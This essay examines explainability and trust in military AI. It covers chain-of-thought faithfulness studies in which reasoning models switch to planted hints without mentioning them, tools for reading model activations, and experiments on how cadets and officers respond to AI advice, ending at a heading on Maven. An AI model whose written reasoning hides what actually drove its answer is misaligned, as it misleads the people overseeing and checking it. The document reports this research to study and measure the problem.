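A language model that accepts images could label the same vehicle and write that the low hull, tracks and small turret indicate a BMP-2. It produces this text a fragment at a time, and each fragment affects the later ones, so the written reasoning is part of how it reaches the answer. But the network also does much calculation that never appears in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote down a wrong step, corrected the error without writing the correction, and reached the right answer, even though the steps as written would have led to a different one.

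The usual test plants a hint. Suppose the image file contains a note from an earlier shift reading "probable BMP-2". If the model answers BTR-70 without the note and BMP-2 with it, the note probably changed the answer, and a full account of the reasoning would mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with multiple-choice questions and 12 reasoning models whose files anyone can download. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The score counts only answers that switched to the hinted option:

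faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Among 10,276 such answers, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent. The worst model managed 39.7 percent and the best 89.9 percent. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
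| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from a database without permission | 79.4% |

An earlier study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found much lower rates. Its summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, gives 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1, both models from early 2025. Young tested DeepSeek R1 too and got 74.8 percent, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit and the scoring was different, so the gap between the studies is not good evidence of rapid progress. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) argues that no single number captures how faithful a model is. Different ways of scoring the same answers moved the overall rate by 12.9 points. The exact percentages are therefore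 uncertain, though even the best model left out the hint in about one switched answer in ten.

An operator will often see less than the researchers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 responses in which a hint had influenced the answer, looking for words that referred to the hint. In 55.4 percent of them, those words appeared in the model's reasoning but not in the final answer that a user would read. Some leading commercial models now show users only a summary of their reasoning, so even an operator who reads the summary may not find any mention of the hint.

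Whether a model's reasoning discloses an influence also depends on where that influence comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or through a software tool, and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models followed the preference without stating this more often when it came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The reasoning also stated the decision less often when the information came as raw material, such as a string of emails, than as a plain summary. Political preferences are very different from target reports, but military software would also get much of its information from databases and raw files, so the effect is worth testing there.

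Asking models to disclose more has not reliably solved this. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information, which narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about the user's message. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) instructed models to report any hints they noticed. The models reported every real hint, but in a control test they also reported hints in 68.2 percent of cases where there were none, enough false reports that an analyst would soon stop reading them. The instruction also cut accuracy by 15.9 points.

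Faithful explanation may be harder still with images. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models visual cues, such as a thicker box around one object. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned visual cues less often than written ones, and the other models almost never mentioned either. Those models are now old, and comparable figures for the latest ones would be useful because targeting software routinely draws boxes on images. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, point to a separate fault, in which a model reaches the right answer through written steps that misdescribe the image, though an analyst could at least catch this by looking at the image.

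Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that fails to mention a hint is not necessarily unfaithful, because a short text has to leave out much of what a large network computes and may be incomplete without being false. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a hint often influences the reasoning as it unfolds, and that the text is not purely a justification for an answer already chosen. *Thought Branches* (2025) looks for where this influence occurs by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found, encouragingly, that unmentioned hints are mostly ones that take little work to use.

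Zaman and Srivastava are right that the hint test can't show that the stated reasons are false. But in intelligence work, an incomplete explanation can do nearly as much damage as a false one. If the system labeled a vehicle a BMP-2 because of the earlier shift's note, but its explanation cites only the hull and tracks, an analyst who has both the note and the label will think two sources agree when there is only one.

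### Reading a model's internals

Researchers can also try to read a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, instead of relying on the model's own account. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools for this on language models. Sparse autoencoders break the activations into features with short labels, such as a topic or a style. Natural-language autoencoders write a description of an activation. Activation oracles are models that answer questions about activations. Each tool had previously helped researchers find hidden behaviour deliberately trained into a model.

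Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tools also help with behaviour that nobody planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's misleading use of the names "max" and "min" caused the error, which appeared once in 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". For many cases like this, AI models from three companies read the original exchange and predicted whether a particular change would alter the behaviour. They did no better with any of the three tools than without them, and this was true for each of two target models.

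The tools almost always described both what the researchers changed and the behaviour that followed, but the natural-language descriptions stated that the change caused the behaviour in only 0.6 percent of the cases where it did. In the radar example, this would be like learning that the network had represented "grass", "turret" and "BMP-2", but not whether "grass" or "turret" led to "BMP-2".

The predictors were AI models and the target models were fairly small, so better tools may do more. For now, reading activations is work for specialists, and operators benefit when a specialist finds a fault and fixes it or writes a warning about it.

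The simplest method in the study is to change the input and run the model again, which requires no access to the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent do this for about one or two dollars per investigation. An analyst could do a crude version by deleting the earlier shift's note or covering the vehicle in the image, then resubmitting the input to see whether the label changes. This takes some time, and a covered image is unnatural, but if the model still answered "BMP-2" with the vehicle covered, that would be strong evidence that the label was based on something else.

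### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks it is a mistake to rely on separate explanations of black box models. She argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Ribeiro and colleagues accept much of this, writing that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They settle for explanations that are accurate for cases similar to the one being explained.

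Rudin would instead use inherently interpretable models, such as a short list of rules or a points system. The explanation is then the calculation itself, so it can't be unfaithful. Rudin also rejects the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that DARPA had sketched. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one error may be unacceptable. It questions whether such decisions ever require a black box.

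The usual reply is that a short list of rules works when each input already means something to people. A rule about an engine's temperature and hours of use is easy to understand. Each radar image in Shaya's experiments has 16,384 pixels, and a rule about pixel 9,012 would be meaningless to people. The pixels must first be converted into features such as hull length, and if a neural network does that, the system again has an opaque step. Language poses the same problem, because no short list of rules can interpret a patrol report as well as a language model can.

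For images, Rudin's answer is a network that classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of known examples. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead describes an image model designed so that people can trace its label to particular patches. The model's maps of those patches changed substantially when researchers randomised its learned parameters. Both designs bring explanations closer to what the system did, but they don't show what the network found in a patch or why it counted two patches as similar. A classifier could still learn to rely on the grass, although testers would have a better chance of noticing.

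Rudin's case for interpretable models is strong for military software that predicts engine failures or scores supply routes from tabular data. Buyers of such software should want evidence that a black box performs better before accepting one. The case is weaker for raw imagery and free text, where armed forces will probably depend on opaque models for some time.

### What happens to a careful operator

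Suppose the classifier based its BMP-2 label on the ground around the vehicle, but the explanation cites tracks and a turret. A careful analyst zooms in, finds both, and approves the label. But a T-72 tank also has both, so this check could not have exposed a T-72 mislabeled as a BMP-2.

Some invented numbers show what the effort was worth. Say the software is right in 80 percent of cases, and the features it cites turn out to be present 95 percent of the time whether the label is right or wrong. After a successful check, the chance that the label is right is still 80 percent. If the cited features were present 95 percent of the time for right labels but only 30 percent for wrong ones, a successful check would be informative:

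(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.93

An analyst who reads an uninformative explanation spends as much time as one who reads an informative one, and probably feels just as reassured. A confident tone adds to the problem. In a study of 800 people, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that it suppressed scrutiny of flawed reasoning.

An unfaithful explanation can still help identify the vehicle. If it happens to point to a feature that only a BMP-2 has, the analyst can use that feature to confirm the label, however the software arrived at it. But the analyst can't learn when the software will fail by studying the picture more closely, because that depends on how the software works. Someone has to test it with altered inputs, preferably before the analyst starts using it.

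Each successful check strengthens the analyst's mistaken idea of how the software works. After a few hundred, the analyst may reasonably believe that it recognises vehicles by their tracks and turrets and will do so anywhere. Shaya trained another network on radar images of civilian vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, where it was 96.8 percent accurate, and then tested it on images from factory, urban and woodland sites. Its accuracy fell to 22.8 percent. A network that was shown only the vehicles did somewhat better, at 30.8 percent, so the background had made the first network less accurate. An analyst whose unit moved to new terrain could face a similar drop while the explanations still listed tracks and turrets. The most diligent analysts would have the longest record of successful checks, and so the most apparent reason not to worry.

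## How do soldiers and officers respond to AI advice?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, doctors or members of the public. Soldiers could be more or less willing than them to accept a machine's advice. They learn to act quickly on incomplete information and to depend on their equipment, which might make them accept advice too readily. But they also learn that a wrong decision can kill someone, which might make them slow to accept it.

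Researchers have recently begun to test how military personnel respond to AI advice. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks they used. American cadets seldom followed wrong advice from an AI. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on information from an AI than on information from a human officer. Australian trainee officers made much the same decisions with or without AI labels on the screen, while an AI did sway Belgian cadets when a decision was morally difficult.

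### American cadets identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet used the wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets did ten rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

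In most rounds the cadet gave an answer, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. The cadet also read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that the testing was still going on. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right or wrong.

The study compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023). These civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university.

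The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough to work out the right answer. Cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. These rates understate the effect of wrong advice, because the totals seem to include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

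These rates include people whose first answer was already wrong and was only confirmed by the AI's mistake. Civilians were probably much more likely to start with a wrong answer, since they got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 percent. If first answers in the main rounds were about as accurate as in practice, wrong advice led roughly 11 percent of cadets and 35 percent of civilians to abandon a right answer.

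The cadets' advantage may therefore have come more from their familiarity with aircraft than with AI. People who can recognise the tail have more reason to reject bad advice than people who are guessing. Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and found that they made no significant difference, but a score from five rounds is a crude measure of skill.

### The 44 percent that refused good advice

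Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the civilians'. It would be alarming if soldiers refused good advice almost half the time, but the trial counts point to a different reading. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so the expected number of easier trials with AI advice is

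236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials, so they must cover nearly every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The advice would have been right in about half of these trials, or 258. Kahn and colleagues counted 229 cases of aversion, which would mean that cadets rejected correct advice 89 percent of the time. That rate is hard to believe, because the cadets mostly got the answer right by themselves.

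This is probably because the researchers counted advice as followed only when a cadet switched to it. A cadet who answered "friendly", got the advice "friendly" and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. According to the paper, this analysis covers only advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals don't fit that description, and the appendix has no breakdown that would explain the mismatch.

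If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, about 199 of the 258 pieces of right advice matched those answers. The other 59 could have corrected a mistake, and the cadets would have refused about 30 of those, or half. This estimate is rough, because a few points' difference in first-answer accuracy would change it a lot.

The paper's comparison of cadets and civilians on this measure is also of little use. If only about half the trials contained correct advice, neither group could have scored much above 50 percent, and both came close to that limit. Their similar rates are therefore weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse to good advice, or that aversion was the more common fault in either group.

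### A sentence about testing

The cadets changed their answers more often when told the adviser was thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when told its testing was unfinished (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them (6.5 and 6.1 percent). Neither factor made a significant difference to the civilians. The paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, without explaining why, but cadets switched less than civilians in both.

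Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as calibrated trust. That response would be sensible outside the laboratory, since a well-tested system usually deserves more trust than an unfinished one. In the experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so cadets gained nothing by believing the description. The finding is still useful for display design, because one sentence about testing changed what the cadets did. Such a sentence could also do harm if the system was tested in summer but is being used in snow.

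### Did training make the difference?

The experiment reported in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) compared two groups that differed in many ways. It did not train anyone, despite the headline, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cadets' education caused the difference in results.

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". But the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. They were all selected by one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the civilians.

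A bigger problem is that the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. In between, chatbots became common among students, as did stories about their mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft is the same task in either year and that the average person's knowledge of AI has not changed much. The first point is fair, but the second is doubtful for people under 25 with a university education. Asked whether AI is more accurate than humans, civilians agreed by a margin of 26.6 points, while cadets disagreed by 6.9. The cadets might have learned that caution from West Point or from three years of using chatbots.

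The cadets scored higher on every measure of AI knowledge and experience, but once the researchers controlled for group, background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The experiment therefore does not show that knowing more about AI protects people from this error. In their earlier survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found something like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. Neither study rules out the possibility that a short introductory course could make matters worse.

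An armed force could test whether training works by randomly assigning soldiers to a course that shows them a system's typical errors, then later measuring how much of its right and wrong advice they accept. In the closest study so far, Khanna and colleagues tested the after-action review and found that it helped strategy gamers who had plenty of time.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

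The largest of the military studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published in July. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the screen and functions of an AI decision-support system used in real targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants considered possible strikes, some with information from the AI system and others with information from human intelligence officers.

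*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers than from AI. The gap was widest when the strike risked a lot of collateral damage, and it closed when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

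The paper calls the added detail "explainable AI". A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) cites the paper's figures and describes this detail as three points of source data accompanying each strike scenario. If that description is right, participants saw some of the evidence behind a recommendation but not how the software had weighed it. This kind of evidence also seemed the most promising in the civilian experiments.

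According to the reader's summary, only the second experiment also included the source data. If so, the reduction in aversion comes from comparing two experiments. This is weaker evidence than giving the data to a random half of one group, because people who took part at different times may have differed in other ways.

A more basic limit is that the researchers measured willingness to approve strikes, not whether the decisions were correct. Suppose officers approve 70 of 100 strikes on a human's information and 60 on an AI's. Aversion to the algorithm does some good if the ten extra refusals spare ten families and some harm if they spare ten rocket launchers, but the approval rates are the same in both cases. The closing of the gap therefore shows that source data made people treat the AI more like a human source, but not that they judged the targets better.

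The finding about automation bias also needs careful interpretation because the researchers compared an AI's information with a human's. A staff that approved 95 percent of strikes from either source would show no bias towards the machine, even though it would hardly be checking anything. The result also does not contradict press accounts of rapid approvals in Gaza, where the Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to identify people to kill, as Fortune (2024) reported. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey, and survey respondents do not have a queue of targets or a commander waiting.

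The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. These factors could affect decisions as much as the source of the information does, and an explanation on a screen would probably do little to counter them.

### Australian trainee officers decide whether to shoot

A task with right answers can show whether AI improves decisions, which an approval study cannot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues filmed short scenes with actors and had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watch twelve clips of about 20 seconds. Each trainee played a gunner controlling a remote weapon from a shelter, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. For each clip, the trainee either clicked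 to shoot or let it run out.

In one set of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past friendly troops with a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels imitating those of Athena AI, software that marks objects in video, and the labels were sometimes wrong.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. The instructions had also warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

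One might suspect that the clips were simply too easy for a label to matter. The published estimates allow a rough check, if they come from an ordinary logistic model, in which

chance of a right decision = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For the sharper clips of the person leaving the cabin, *x* is 0.84 + 1.72 when the person has a rifle and 0.84 − 1.72 when the person has a camera. That gives a 93 percent chance of a right decision with the rifle and 29 percent with the camera. The trainees apparently shot most of the people who carried only a camera. A correct label could have prevented many of those mistakes, but there is no sign that it did.

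The clips of people walking past were much easier. Participants made the right decision about 95 percent of the time, so a correct label could improve accuracy only slightly. A wrong label could still have reduced accuracy, but the researchers again detected no such effect.

With only 81 participants, though, the study could have missed a real effect. In the sharper cabin clips, the estimate for correct labels was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21. That is compatible with a true effect that raised a 50 percent chance of deciding correctly to 60 percent, or lowered it to 40. The briefing also said that local civilians carried weapons, so even a correct "rifle" label would not show the gunner whether the person meant any harm.

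### Advice on questions with no right answer

Nobody can verify the right answer to some military decisions, even afterwards. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Belgian researchers asked cadets to play drone operators and decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets made these decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative AI.

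The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases. Cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, but an indirect measure of their sense of control over their actions rose in the difficult cases. The lower sense of responsibility is still a concern. Matschak and colleagues found a similar link among people valuing cars, where those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to abandon a right answer.

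In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with an adviser called SIEMA, which helped them gather intelligence and validate targets in a simulated command post. The adviser was a humanlike robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. At the end, each cadet considered a hypothetical war and chose one of five ways to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. About four million civilians would die if every soldier was saved, and about six million soldiers would die if every civilian was saved.

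The cadets chose once without advice, again after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the adviser recommended protecting civilians. The first recommendation changed the choices of 49 percent of the cadets advised by the robot and 48 percent of those advised by the human. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again after the second recommendation, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

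The study had no comparison group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because they were asked again. But the cadets moved one way after the first recommendation and mostly back after the second, which suggests that the advice caused the changes. The robot's advice influenced them about as much as the human's. Its influence also faded as soon as they heard the opposite case, so an officer who hears only one recommendation may be giving the adviser's answer more than a settled view. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values together.

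DARPA's In the Moment program uses battlefield medicine to study whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI that decides as they would. The question matters most in triage, where medics with too many casualties must choose whom to treat first and experienced medics often disagree.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for the program in which 263 civilians with no medical training responded to triage scenarios. Some saw the AI's explanations automatically, some had to press a button to see them, and some had none. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI chose the same option as the participant. People without explanations tended to trust the AI less, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

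Explanations had the most effect on participants who already agreed with the AI. This is unhelpful for catching mistakes, because medics most need an explanation when they disagree with the AI and have to find out whether they or the AI missed something. The participants were not medics, so military researchers would still need to test whether medics respond the same way.

The British trial did use military medics. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) worked with DARPA in October 2025 at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The researchers first recorded each medic's priorities, such as whether to treat an injured attacker before a victim, or to favour a casualty from a similar military background. The medics then worked through mass-casualty scenes in virtual reality. Afterwards they reviewed decisions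 by another "medic", an AI set to match or contradict their own priorities, and decided whether they would delegate to it.

Dstl's account of the trial, published in March 2026, gives no results. The trial also tests a narrower question than its title suggests, because the medics did not know until afterwards that they were judging an AI. It can show whether people delegate to someone who shares their values, but medics might respond differently if they knew they were delegating to a machine. Delegating to a like-minded AI would also reproduce the medic's own priorities, including any that a second medic should have challenged.

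### What senior officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the American armed forces choose their generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55. The survey used a conjoint design, in which respondents rate a series of imaginary systems with randomly combined features and the researcher works out how much each feature affects the ratings.

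On a scale from zero to one, the officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and protection (0.66) than for strikes. They also preferred systems under some human control, systems that saved more soldiers and civilians, and systems subject to international regulation.

These preferences are reasonable, but they show only how officers judge a system from a description. An officer could rate a precise, well-regulated system highly and still overrule it whenever it disagreed with the staff. Lushenko varied nine features, but whether the system explained itself was not among them, so the survey cannot show how much senior officers value explanation. It does suggest that evidence of accuracy and rules about use would reassure them, and a test report could provide the evidence of accuracy without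 any explanation on the screen.

### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Subject of the advice | Could they check it? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 American cadets | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Yes, in the easier rounds | Changes of answer |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Possible strikes | Partly, with source data | Approval |
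| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Objects in a video | Usually, by looking | Right decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* | Belgian cadets | Attacks that risked civilians | Not in the moral cases | Decisions and felt responsibility |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 American cadets | Soldiers' lives against civilians' | No | Changes of judgement |

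Whether people could see the evidence for themselves best explains the results. The American cadets in the aircraft study and the Australian trainees had a picture in front of them, and both groups mostly stuck to what they thought it showed. The Belgian cadets, and the American cadets with a long-term adviser, had to weigh one kind of harm against another, which they could not have settled by looking harder. Advice changed many of their decisions.

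In a chain of command, the analyst who studies the image is therefore best placed to resist a bad label, but the commander who approves the strike may see only a summary and a judgement about acceptable harm. The commander then has less evidence with which to question the machine's recommendation. Showing commanders the source data might narrow that difference, which would fit the Israeli result.

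The effect of high stakes varies across studies. Israeli personnel were more reluctant to act on an AI's information when more civilians were at risk, and Lushenko cites research by Macdonald and Schneider in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Yet the AI influenced the Belgian cadets, who also had to consider collateral damage.

In the Israeli experiments, distrust of AI may be hard to separate from reluctance to kill, because rejecting the AI's information meant not striking. A cautious person would do the same with weak information from any source. A useful follow-up would have the AI recommend holding fire. If people struck anyway, they would be showing distrust, and the consequences could be worse. Kahn and colleagues mention such a case from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account,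 the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

How often the advice is right also affects whether people accept it. The advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong half the time, and the Australian instructions warned about errors, so both groups had reason to be sceptical. Armed forces will try to field systems that are right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. A cadet who resists wrong advice at first might accept it after a few hundred correct recommendations in a row, so the rate of 8.3 percent is probably too optimistic for a good system in daily use.

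Finally, a study's design limits what it can show about the people in it. An officer rating an imaginary system has no real advice to check and risks nothing by sounding cautious. The Australian trainees at least had to decide while the scene was moving, but they knew that no one would die. Neither they nor the West Point cadets had a superior asking why they were taking so long to decide.

### Conditions that remain untested

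None of these experiments tested people who had been awake all night, were in danger, or had already approved two hundred recommendations that day. Fatigue and danger could plausibly make people rely on the machine more, because they have less energy to check it, or make them fall back on habit and ignore it. Experiments on rested volunteers cannot show which is more likely.

Researchers know almost as little about how people respond to AI advice over months of use. The cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study worked with their adviser for three months, but the researchers measured its influence with a single hypothetical dilemma at the end. Nobody recorded how often the cadets accepted its intelligence reports in the first week and the twelfth, or whether they noticed when it was wrong. Such a record would show whether they had drifted from checking the reports to approving them routinely.

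The aircraft study also could not measure whether people miss what a machine fails to flag, because all its advice concerned aircraft the cadets were already looking at. Its main results come from rounds in which the cadets could see enough to check the advice, so they provide little evidence of how an analyst with a blurred image would decide whether to believe the software.

The participants were mostly future officers, but many of the people who will use these systems are sergeants and other enlisted specialists. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers, and they propose experiments on whole teams. Team experiments matter because a unit's procedures can create over-reliance even when no individual is biased. If a standing order requires the night shift to forward everything the software rates above 80 percent, even a sceptical analyst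 will forward it.

Armed forces could study several of these conditions during existing exercises. They could insert a few wrong recommendations into a long shift, record each operator's judgement before and after the advice, and compare the first hour with the twelfth. The operators would have to know in general that such tests occur, which might make them more careful, but the comparison between hours would still be informative.

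## What can an operator check at wartime speed?

Real operations include the danger and fatigue that the experiments left out, but they are harder to draw conclusions from because nobody can rerun a battle with a different display. But official inquiries into two older disasters recorded what the machines displayed and what the crews believed, so it is possible to ask whether an explanation would have changed anything.

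### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

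The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar. A US Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor, but crew members had reported that it was descending and speeding up.

Kahn and colleagues describe this as a crew rejecting a correct identification, which slightly overstates what Aegis did. The system displayed a track without identifying the aircraft as an airliner, and the crew had to work out what it was.

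Their mistake seems to have begun with a transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. Military aircraft have their own type of code, and an operator briefly saw one and reported an F-14. The inquiry concluded that the operator had probably left the equipment set to the distance of the airport and so picked up a reply from an aircraft on the ground there. Someone checked a timetable of civilian flights but missed flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late.

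Once the crew expected an F-14, they interpreted later evidence to fit. The inquiry blamed stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data". The displays made this easier because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Someone had to read it from a small panel and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. According to one later theory, a mix-up over track numbers may also have contributed. Aegis had replaced the flight's first track number with the one another ship had given it, and the old number went to a distant aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received that aircraft's data.

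Explaining the machine's reasoning would have helped little here, because Aegis had reached no conclusion to explain. The crew lacked an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing and a note that the military code came from the direction and distance of the airfield. Both count as transparency. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the inquiry and called for work on the Aegis displays to make vital data easier to find.

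Even a better display might have failed, because the crew misread correct numbers. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, had much of the same information and judged the aircraft to be no threat, but his ship was not in a gun battle. The comparison suggests that training for stress mattered as much as the display. More time would probably have helped too, though a crew that had misread several altitudes in a row could have misread the next one.

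### One minute at a Patriot battery

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total.

Patriot's software followed rules written by people, comparing the speed, height and path of each track with criteria for various threats. As the Tornado descended towards its base, it met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

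The British board of inquiry found many causes. The criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq might have. The battery had no working link to its headquarters, which might have had more information, and lacked some of the codes for recognising friendly aircraft. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The board also noted that crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

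An on-screen explanation would have read something like "fast, descending, heading for this battery". It would have been faithful, because those were the rules the system applied, and the crew could have confirmed every item. But a Tornado coming in to land had the same features as the missile, so confirming them would have made the crew more certain without improving their accuracy.

Narrower criteria, complete codes and a link to headquarters might have helped, but someone had to arrange them before the crew sat down. Waiting would probably have worked too, since the board thought the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is a poor general rule because it is dangerous for a crew whose radar may be the target of a real missile.

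The crew could also have used a sense of how rare real missiles were. In its 2005 report on Patriot, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. Suppose the software mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented for this example:

false alarms / all alarms = 4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

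Nearly a third of the alarms would be false, even though the software would almost never misjudge an aircraft. A crew can learn this in training, so it doesn't need to spend time reading about it during an attack.

The Navy aircraft shootdown was a different kind of failure. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews were keeping their launchers on standby as a safeguard after the Tornado was shot down. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The people in charge had not predicted that their order would make it fire. A warning that the battery would fire on reaching "ready" would have been more useful to them than any explanation of why the software reported a missile. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software,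 displays and training to match.

### From sensor to strike in Maven

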